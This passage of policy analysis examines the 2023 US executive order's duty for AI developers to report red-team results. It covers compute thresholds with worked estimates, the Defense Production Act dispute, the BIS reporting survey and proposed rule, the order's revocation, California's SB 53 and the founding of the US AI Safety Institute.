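Section 4.2 of the US order contains nothing comparable to the duty to test that the EU adopted in 2024. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce systemic risks.

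Requiring companies to disclose test results without requiring them to test could discourage testing, because a company that doesn't test has no bad results to report. Heim and Koessler expected the opposite, arguing that the reporting requirement would "strongly push" companies to test because a blank answer would look irresponsible to the regulator. This seems right for the large developers, which already ran red-team exercises. Most had promised in July to continue them, so the order would add a duty to disclose the results. The argument is weaker for a developer such as Elon Musk's xAI, which never signed the July commitments and would have been pushed to test only by the embarrassment of a blank answer.

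The clause also gave the government no access to the model. Officials would receive a company's account of its own tests, but couldn't repeat them, try other prompts or check that the tested version matched the released one. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on industry and national defence that Biden invoked, allows the government to inspect a company's "premises or property" as well as demand reports, according to the passage Commerce quoted in its proposal. The order didn't try to use this inspection power to test models, and it is doubtful that the power extends that far. Lawyers would soon dispute whether the act supported even the reports.

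The order also called for the government to prepare to run its own tests. Section 4.1(b) required the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI systems could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, along with testbeds (facilities for running such tests). The department was to consult private laboratories only "as appropriate", and the section didn't require any company to bring a model to the testbed.

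Finally, the clause gave nobody the power to stop a release. Section 4.2 provided no next step, even if a report described a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon. It didn't require a waiting period between the report and the launch, or even that the report come first. The closest the order came to a rule about timing was in section 2, a statement of policy addressed to government agencies, which calls for mechanisms to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use".

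### How the White House described it

*President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House fact sheet from the day of the signing, accurately states in its heading that developers of the most powerful systems must share "their safety test results". The details below the heading go further than the order in several places.

| Fact sheet | Text of the order |
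|---|---|
| Companies must share the results of "all red-team safety tests" | Until NIST's guidance exists, tests on four dangers; afterwards, relevant tests based on the guidance |
| NIST will set "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing" | NIST will write guidelines that enable developers to test |
| The measures will ensure that systems are safe "before companies make them public" | Companies report on an ongoing basis, with no deadline tied to release |

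The first difference matters least in practice, because the four dangers were the ones that worried security officials most. Still, the interim rule left out tests for racial bias, which count as red teaming under the order's definition. The last difference is serious because sharing a test result can't ensure that a system is safe. At best, an official learns that the system is unsafe and then has to find some other power to act or persuade the company to do so.

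Some news reports went further than the fact sheet. In *Biden executive order imposes new rules for AI. Here's what they are*, Zahn (2023) wrote for ABC News that companies "must conduct safety tests" and that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product after a worrying result. Section 4.2 contains neither requirement. The same article quoted Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, who thought the order lacked "an enforcement and implementation mechanism", which is closer to the text. Axios got the main point right with the word "some" in its headline, *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023). Reading the order as a testing requirement is an easy mistake to make. Heim and Koessler write in their introduction that it requires companies to conduct red teaming, but explain ten pages later that it doesn't.

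### The interim thresholds

Section 4.2(b) supplied the test that companies could apply in advance. It told Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, three numbers would apply:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros);
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
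- a computing cluster in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The first two numbers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The third measures a computing cluster's speed. Owners of a cluster that met this threshold had to report its existence, location and computing power whether or not they trained anything on it.

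It isn't entirely clear how the thresholds relate to the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k). Section 4.2(b) applies the duty to "any model" above a threshold, which suggests that the threshold replaces the definition. The duty would then cover a very large weather model, although it is no use for making weapons. Commerce's 2024 proposal instead referred to dual-use foundation models "that meet technical conditions", which implies that a model had to satisfy both. The biological threshold supports the first reading. A model that predicts protein structures doesn't work across a wide range of contexts and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. If such models also had to meet the definition, the biological threshold would cover almost no models.

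The biological threshold has other problems. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in rented chips, on optimistic assumptions and excluding staff and earlier experiments. At the same rate, a run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which many laboratories could afford. But the order requires only "companies" to report on models, although it requires "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report clusters. A university that trained a biological model above the threshold would apparently not have had to report it. Heim and Koessler were also unsure that the threshold made sense, because researchers know much less about how compute affects specialised biological tools, and the quality of the data seems to matter more. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement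 for Advanced AI Developers* notes that Commerce later set these models aside for a separate survey.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. During training, calculating how to adjust each parameter takes roughly four more operations.

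For a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the general threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the company must report. Training reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but nothing special happens to the model at that point. A developer that preferred not to report could stop at 16 trillion and lose very little quality.

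The first of these runs could still cross the threshold, because developers go on training a model after the main run. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute, but about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model or similar system. An extra 1% would bring the total to 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. An extra 14% would bring it to 1.03 × 10^26, and the company would have to report. The order refers to the computing power used to train the model but doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts. The EU's AI Act includes it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because other companies may fine-tune the same model many times and someone would have to recalculate the total each time.

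The amount of computation also depends on the model's design. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the rule counts only the parameters used. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

In October 2023, the general threshold was higher than the training compute of any known model. Researchers estimated that GPT-4 had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler could find no model officially reported above the threshold as of July 2024, although one biological model had probably passed the lower threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos still knew of none in February 2025. By then, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* listed the order as revoked,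 so its model threshold may never have applied to a finished general-purpose model. While the order was in force, the threshold could still apply to companies that planned one.

### How large a reportable cluster was

The size of a reportable cluster depends on the chip. NVIDIA's A100, the standard chip for training AI before 2023, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers that developers commonly used. A cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The newer H100 is roughly three times as fast, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them.

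The order doesn't specify the kind of number, which changes the answer a lot. Chips handle less precise 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Manufacturers also advertise a speed "with sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the figure again.

| Chip and way of counting | Operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 trillion | about 320,000 |
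| H100, 16-bit | about 990 trillion | about 100,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | about 1,980 trillion | about 50,000 |
| H100, 8-bit with sparsity | about 3,960 trillion | about 25,000 |

A company with 30,000 H100s could therefore defend either answer. The phrase "theoretical maximum computing capacity" suggests using the highest advertised speed, but that speed assumes sparsity, which helps little in training, and the order specifies capacity "for training AI". Commerce's 2024 proposal settled part of this by counting operations without sparsity, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposal also raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

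On the 16-bit count, a company could train a reportable model on a cluster that wasn't reportable. Real training reaches perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months, a normal length for a large training run. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need only about 12 days. The cluster rule mainly gave officials a list of places where companies could train much larger models later.

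### Compute as a trigger

The case for a compute threshold starts from the problem with section 3(k). Officials care about capability, but developers can measure it only once they have a model, and the order asked for reports on models still being planned. Developers can estimate compute before training because they have to budget for the chips. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, add that the calculation takes few resources and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. The number of users, another possible trigger, is known only after release.

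Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but these relationships are loose. They conclude that a compute threshold should be used to select models for closer examination, and that decisions about safeguards should depend on later tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The order fits this advice fairly well, because a developer whose harmless model was covered by mistake only had to file reports.

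In the main academic critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asks whether a model's risks change at some level of compute. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with an obvious interest in the outcome. Cohere's own primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), argues that better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without much more compute. For example, it notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and that Aya 23 8B outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

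These examples show less than they seem to, because parameters are only one of the two factors in training compute and the small model in each pair is the newer one. They show that developers learn to get more out of a given amount of compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but not that small models beat the largest ones of the same year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first.

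The threshold going out of date is still a real problem, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, because a dangerous ability will take less compute each year. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since otherwise the duty spreads to small companies. Any evidence that models above the threshold are harmless is also a reason to raise it. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so a developer at 10^25 would reach 10^26 in around 20 months. The order required Commerce to update the threshold but didn't specify how. The Institute for Law & AI, which also prefers compute thresholds for now, warns that without updates a law may soon stop covering the systems it was meant for.

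Cohere also objected that compute doesn't account for how people use a model, and that a threshold above every existing model draws attention away from present harms. Transformer conceded that compute is a poor guide to problems such as racial bias or fake sexual images, but said the threshold is meant for dangers that current models don't yet pose. This is a fair answer as long as current models don't pose those dangers, because if a model of GPT-4's size had turned out to be dangerous, the order would not have covered it.

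If direct tests of capability replaced the threshold, as some critics want, someone would still have to decide which models to test. Testing all of them would burden start-ups far more than a threshold that only a few rich companies can reach, and in Transformer's view, most of the effort would go on models with no realistic chance of being dangerous.

Developments after 2023 weakened the case for a compute threshold more than the examples of small models did. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or use more compute when the model answers questions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the last method familiar by working through problems at length before answering. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability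 that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold, in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

Heim and Koessler had anticipated some of this. They cited estimates that improvements after the main training run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, enough to lift a model from 10^25 to the equivalent of 10^26. But they argued that the largest models benefit from the same improvements, so the ranking stays much the same and the largest models still need the most scrutiny. This argument supports using compute to find the most capable models, but it doesn't show that danger begins at any particular number. Ansari took a similar position in 2026, arguing that training compute no longer determines capability among leading models but that a threshold is still useful for picking out models that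 deserve attention.

Officials would also have had to trust the compute figures that companies reported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the US order nor the EU's act included an independent technical way to verify those figures or to detect a training run that a company had left out. Transformer considered secret training unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. Sastry and colleagues (2024) warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that even honest reporting carries a risk, because a government store of commercially and strategically valuable information could attract spies.

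The next presidential order on testing frontier models stopped using compute to decide which models it covered. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. This assessment is a better guide to the danger than compute, at least for cyberattacks, but developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered. Under the 2023 order, an engineer could usually have done so in a minute from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Now developers have to ask the government through a voluntary framework. That framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models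 it covers among the things that outsiders didn't know.

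## How the reporting duty was carried out and revoked

The October 2023 order gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start the reporting. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence suppliers, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. BIS later wrote in the Federal Register that the survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS didn't name the companies. It proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never made it final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the duty to report lasted just under a year in practice.

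### What the survey collected

Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, described the survey at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on the day BIS issued it. She said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data "so we can review it". Her description was broader than the order, which covered only models above its compute thresholds. *Wired* reported in *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) that Raimondo did not say what the government might do with the information.

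Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the survey among the order's completed 90-day tasks. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview published by The Independent that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". But the order didn't require companies to run tests or to report before a launch.

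Officials gave their fullest public account of the replies on the order's first anniversary. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeated this almost word for word. Neither document stated how many companies had replied, what their tests had found or whether any official had acted on a result, and neither mentioned the protection of model weights, which the order also listed.

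The law required some of this silence. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the survey, forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Companies had good reason to want that protection, since they were handing over training plans that their rivals would have wanted to see. But because of it, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce received detailed test reports or only brief assurances.

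### The power to demand information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to ensure that industry could supply the military. Title I lets the president give government orders priority, and Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains a less familiar power to gather information. The executive order invoked the Act without naming a section, as the law firm Covington & Burling noted in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

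BIS later relied on section 705, in Title VII, which allows the president to obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence. An earlier order had delegated it to Commerce, which passed it to BIS.

To use section 705, BIS had to connect chatbots to defence production. Its argument in the Federal Register was roughly that makers of aircraft, tanks, signals equipment and security software already use AI, and that more general models could improve their products. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models, in case it had to stimulate production. The government also needed to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the models, and how they fail, because an unreliable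 model in a weapon could kill people. It needed to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use them.

This emphasis differs from Buchanan's. The White House presented the reports as protecting the public from unsafe products, while BIS presented them as a study of military supply. The same test results could serve both purposes, but Congress wrote the Act for the second, and most of the legal dispute concerned the difference between the two.

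### Was the Act stretched too far?

Republicans in Congress objected within weeks. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She complained that he had used it to demand information about AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories.

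Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, made a more detailed case against the order at a House hearing in March 2024. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the Act exists to spur defence production in emergencies and that there was no emergency, since AI was not in short supply and the order itself described the technology as advancing rapidly. Chilson also objected that Congress was considering dozens of AI bills and that a president could not pre-empt it with a general reference to an old statute. Chilson argued that the order would produce little except "reams of filings" and a precedent for regulating the economy by presidential command.

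The emergency argument is the weakest of these. Section 705 doesn't mention an emergency, and the Act's stated purposes include meeting defence needs in peacetime. The Defense Department routinely uses the Act, putting a priority rating in virtually all eligible contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The argument about Congress depends on the others, because a president who uses a power Congress has already granted isn't taking over Congress's role.

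Some critics also attacked a stricter policy than Biden had adopted. Twenty state attorneys general, whose letter Chilson quoted, wrote that companies would have to "conduct various tests based on federal regulations". The Cato Institute's *White House Overreach on AI*, testimony from the same hearing, referred to "government run" red teaming. Section 4.2 contained no such programme. A compulsory government test would have needed much firmer legal support than a request for documents, so these objections were weaker against the actual policy.

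Mehra (2025) made the better argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra conceded that section 705's broad language would give the president considerable discretion to demand reports from AI developers. But the reports must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act, and its purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. The order also covered fraud, bias, lost jobs and weak competition. If officials wanted the information mainly to design future regulations, they were using a defence survey for a purpose other than defence.

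Mehra drew on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which concerned an order President Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. The appeals court required a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes, even though the law gave the president wide discretion. Mehra thought a court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language. The major questions argument seems harder to win, because the reporting duty affected perhaps a dozen rich companies and didn't stop them from doing anything.

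The government replied that it had been doing similar work for decades. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cited its "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys" in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). BIS ran these surveys for the armed forces, NASA and other parts of government. Most asked about employment, suppliers, finances, research and investment, and some added a few unusual questions for a particular industry.

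That history supports the January survey fairly well. A study of who can build large models, with what chips and how securely, resembles a study of who can build rocket motors. Requests for red-team results are less usual, but a military buyer has an interest in how a product fails. Even the questions about biological weapons have some connection to the Act, because it defines national defence to include homeland security.

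The history gives less support to a permanent quarterly reporting duty. Chilson had objected to the word "ongoing" in the order, and a study with no end date starts to resemble supervision. BIS answered that the industry was changing too fast for a single survey. A court might have accepted this, but none ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably meant the Title I powers of compulsion, which go much further than a demand for reports. Biden's order had set a precedent that made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, though it did little to show that Hegseth's demand was lawful. Rozenshtein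 also pointed out that Republicans had called the much milder reporting duty "overreach".

### The proposed quarterly rule

BIS had treated the January survey as a pilot. On 9 September 2024 it announced a proposed rule that would make reporting permanent and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and its threshold for computing clusters, the latter with the changes already described.

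Each quarter, a company would have had to email BIS if it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions about training, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. After reporting something, it would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row.

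The proposal clarified several points in the order. It defined training to include fine-tuning, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as engineers normally do. It also covered universities and individuals, so an academic laboratory could no longer avoid reporting by arguing that it wasn't a company. The question about red-team results no longer referred to NIST's guidance. This change would have closed the possible loophole for companies that tested by their own methods.

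The rule didn't require a company to send BIS its test results before releasing a model. Suppose a company planned to train a model above the threshold from 1 August to 31 October, test it in November and release it on 10 December. The company would first report the plan in its notice of 15 April, more than three months before training began, and would report the training again on 15 October. If BIS sent questions on 20 October, the answers would be due by 19 November, when the company could truthfully reply that its red teaming was unfinished. The next notice would be due on 15 January, five weeks after the release. BIS could ask for the results sooner, but it might still not learn of a bad result until after the release.

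BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It also noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", which may explain why the range started at zero. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work.

Mehra expected the order's reporting requirements to be much more costly, because companies might need specialist staff and have to delay their products. The bureau's figure may well be too low, as agencies' estimates of paperwork often are. But even ten times as much work would cost little compared with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, and the proposal contained no waiting period to delay a release.

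BIS specifically asked for comments on whether quarterly notices were the right frequency, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and whether it had set the thresholds correctly. The question about collection and storage was probably the most awkward for the government, because the proposal included confidentiality rules but did not explain how BIS would protect the files from spies.

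### NIST's guidance on misuse

The US institute, by then part of NIST, published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) for public comment on 26 July 2024. NIST thus met the order's 270-day deadline for its guidance on the last day, with a text that it still expected to change.

The draft covered how to manage the risk that people would deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. It advised developers to predict what a planned model might be able to do, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk of misuse through methods such as red teaming, and address that risk before deployment. It also advised them to watch for misuse after release and to publish information about their methods. The draft was not a pass-or-fail test, and Commerce described its frameworks as voluntary.

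A second draft followed on 15 January 2025, with more detailed advice on cyber, chemical and biological risks and more attention to models with public weights. The comment period was to run until March. Trump took office five days after the draft was published, so AI 800-1 was never finished while the order was in force. The order's interim rule, under which companies reported whatever relevant red teaming they had done, was therefore probably the only version of the duty that ever applied.

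### Revocation

Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order. On 20 January 2025 he revoked it, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, in the executive order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In its opening section, he accused the previous administration of filling the government with unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical practices, and criticised diversity, border and climate policies, but gave no reason specific to AI.

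Another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the reasons for the revocation three days later. It described existing AI policies as obstacles to innovation and set a goal of American dominance in AI. It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy. In July, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

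The word "foreshadowed" suggests that the main complaint was about what might come next. A few reports a year from the richest technology companies were not much of an obstacle to innovation, but a government that collects test results may later want to act on them. The order's opponents feared this later action, which many of its supporters hoped for.

The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect the reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. BIS's power to survey industry came from the Act and from an older order on how agencies should use it, so a later administration could have sent AI developers another survey without new legislation. Congress had extended the Act through September 2026, as Rozenshtein noted that February. The new president ended the 2023 duty because he didn't want it, and no one had established by then whether it was lawful.

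### How many finished models the duty could have caught

The best public evidence suggests that no finished general-purpose model crossed the 10^26 threshold while the order was in force. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first to do so was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, about a month after the revocation. Epoch AI puts Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

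These are the institute's estimates for some of the largest earlier models, with Grok-3 for comparison:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

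Most developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would leave GPT-4o below the threshold but could put Gemini 1.0 Ultra slightly above it. Epoch AI also has no figure for a few models, including OpenAI's o1. The general threshold therefore probably covered no finished models, and it would be surprising if it covered more than one or two.

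This makes the White House's statement that companies had reported red-team results somewhat puzzling. The companies may have sent results for models below the threshold, or for early versions of larger ones. BIS had surveyed companies that were planning large models, and it may have asked about their current models too, but there is no way to tell without the survey or the replies. If the companies did report on smaller models, officials received more information than the order entitled them to.

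The duty could still apply to training plans. xAI was training Grok-3 in late 2024, so it should have reported the run before the order was revoked. The duty would have been most useful in this case, because xAI had not signed the July 2023 commitments. But by the time the public could use Grok-3, xAI no longer had a federal duty to report the model's red-teaming results.

The order's threshold was set for the next generation of models, which arrived just after the order ended. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the order had survived with its threshold unchanged, companies would have begun reporting test results steadily in 2025. A few years later, BIS would have had to raise the threshold or hire many more people to read the results.

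### Reporting returns in state law

California created its own reporting duty eight months after the federal one was revoked. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold as the federal duty, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

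Large developers have to provide four main kinds of information:

- **A safety framework.** The company publishes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must follow what it has published. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident involving dangers such as weapons assistance, cyberattacks or loss of control.
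- **A report on each new frontier model.** The company publishes this no later than the model's release. It summarises the risk assessments and their results, and describes how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Assessments of internal use.** The company regularly sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.
- **Serious safety incidents.** The company reports these to the same office within 15 days, or alerts an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

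Smaller developers above the compute threshold must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

SB 53 is stronger than the federal duty in two ways that matter for testing. A large developer must publish a method for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it, so it can't skip testing and leave the section blank. It must also publish the results by the day of release, which would have settled the argument over Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But California doesn't require advance notice of training runs, so it learns about a new model much later than BIS would have. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, and the law gives state officials no right to test a model themselves.

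New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. After amendments that brought it closer to California's, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government grew more opposed to such laws over the same period. The July 2025 action plan proposed withholding some federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" ones. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still came into force three weeks later as planned.

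## The US AI Safety Institute as announced in November 2023

The October order gave NIST many testing tasks, including the red-teaming guidelines, but didn't create a body to do them. The Biden administration announced one, the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed the order. The announcement came during the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park.

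Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech at the US embassy in London, and Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, announced it at the summit. The White House and the Commerce Department also published written versions. Vice President Harris (2023) said that she and Biden "have established" the institute, while the Department of Commerce (2023) wrote that it "will establish" the institute. The future tense was more accurate, since the institute had no director and no money of its own.

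### The listed tasks

Commerce placed the institute inside NIST and gave it three specific tasks:

- **Standards for AI models.** The institute would help to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models.
- **Standards for authenticating content.** These would help people tell whether AI had generated a picture, a recording or a piece of text.
- **Test environments.** The institute would give researchers somewhere to evaluate new risks and address known harms. A test environment is a computer system on which people can run a model, attack it and record what happens without affecting anything outside.

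Only the test environments involve running models. The press release says "researchers" would do this, but doesn't specify who they are or where they would get the models. Without a company's help, they could test only models that were already public.

In the press release's broader opening, Commerce wrote that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". An agency can do this by running tests itself or by writing methods for others to use, and the three tasks mostly describe writing methods.

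### Would the institute test models itself?

The White House (2023) fact sheet came closest to promising government tests. It describes an institute creating guidelines, tools and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities "and conducting evaluations including red-teaming". This most naturally means that the institute's staff would run evaluations, but it could also mean that the institute would only write guidelines for conducting them.

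Harris promised "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", which again doesn't specify who does the testing. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, kept close to the press release and spoke of "testing environments to evaluate both known risks and emerging risks at the frontier". According to a news report that Rappler carried the same day, the institute would itself evaluate the risks of frontier models. The reporter may have shortened the sentence, or Raimondo may have spoken more loosely on the day. The report also quotes lines that aren't in the prepared text, such as "the private sector must step up".

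In January 2024, an Associated Press interviewer asked Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on AI, whether NIST would choose the models for government red teaming. The interviewer wrongly assumed that the executive order required developers to submit large models for such testing. Tabassi replied that NIST's work would "include some evaluations", but that NIST would not assign red teaming. She said its job was to help industry develop sound standards.

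### No power to demand a model

The announcement relied on the president's instructions and NIST's existing legal authorities. Congress had passed no statute creating the institute. The next day, NIST invited outsiders to work with the institute, citing legal authorities that cover its general functions, AI standards work and research agreements with other organisations. None of them lets NIST demand a model from a company. In March 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, still described the institute as "established on a temporary basis" and wanted Congress to act.

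Harris told the London audience that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of public safety, and she called for legislation. Meanwhile, the administration relied on cooperation. In opening remarks at a workshop for the institute on 17 November, Commerce described its approach as combining "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and the ability to evaluate models (NIST, 2023).

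If the institute had wanted to examine a chatbot in January 2024, two months before its planned release, it could have asked the developer for access. If the developer had refused, the institute could not have fined it, obtained the model through a court or delayed the release. It could have waited for the launch and opened an account. The order's reporting duty would not have helped much, because companies sent their reports to BIS, a different part of the Commerce Department, and the November announcement didn't mention sharing them with the institute.

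No company agreed to submit models to the new institute. The British government obtained a statement on testing from leading developers the day after the institute was announced. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the US institute would focus on carrying out policy and the British one on research.

### Why NIST

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to meet a growing demand for standardised scientific measurements. The agency now produces measurements and technical standards for products ranging from atomic clocks to election equipment, and companies mostly follow them by choice. "We're not a regulatory agency," Tabassi said in Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023), adding that policymakers, industry and academics used its work.

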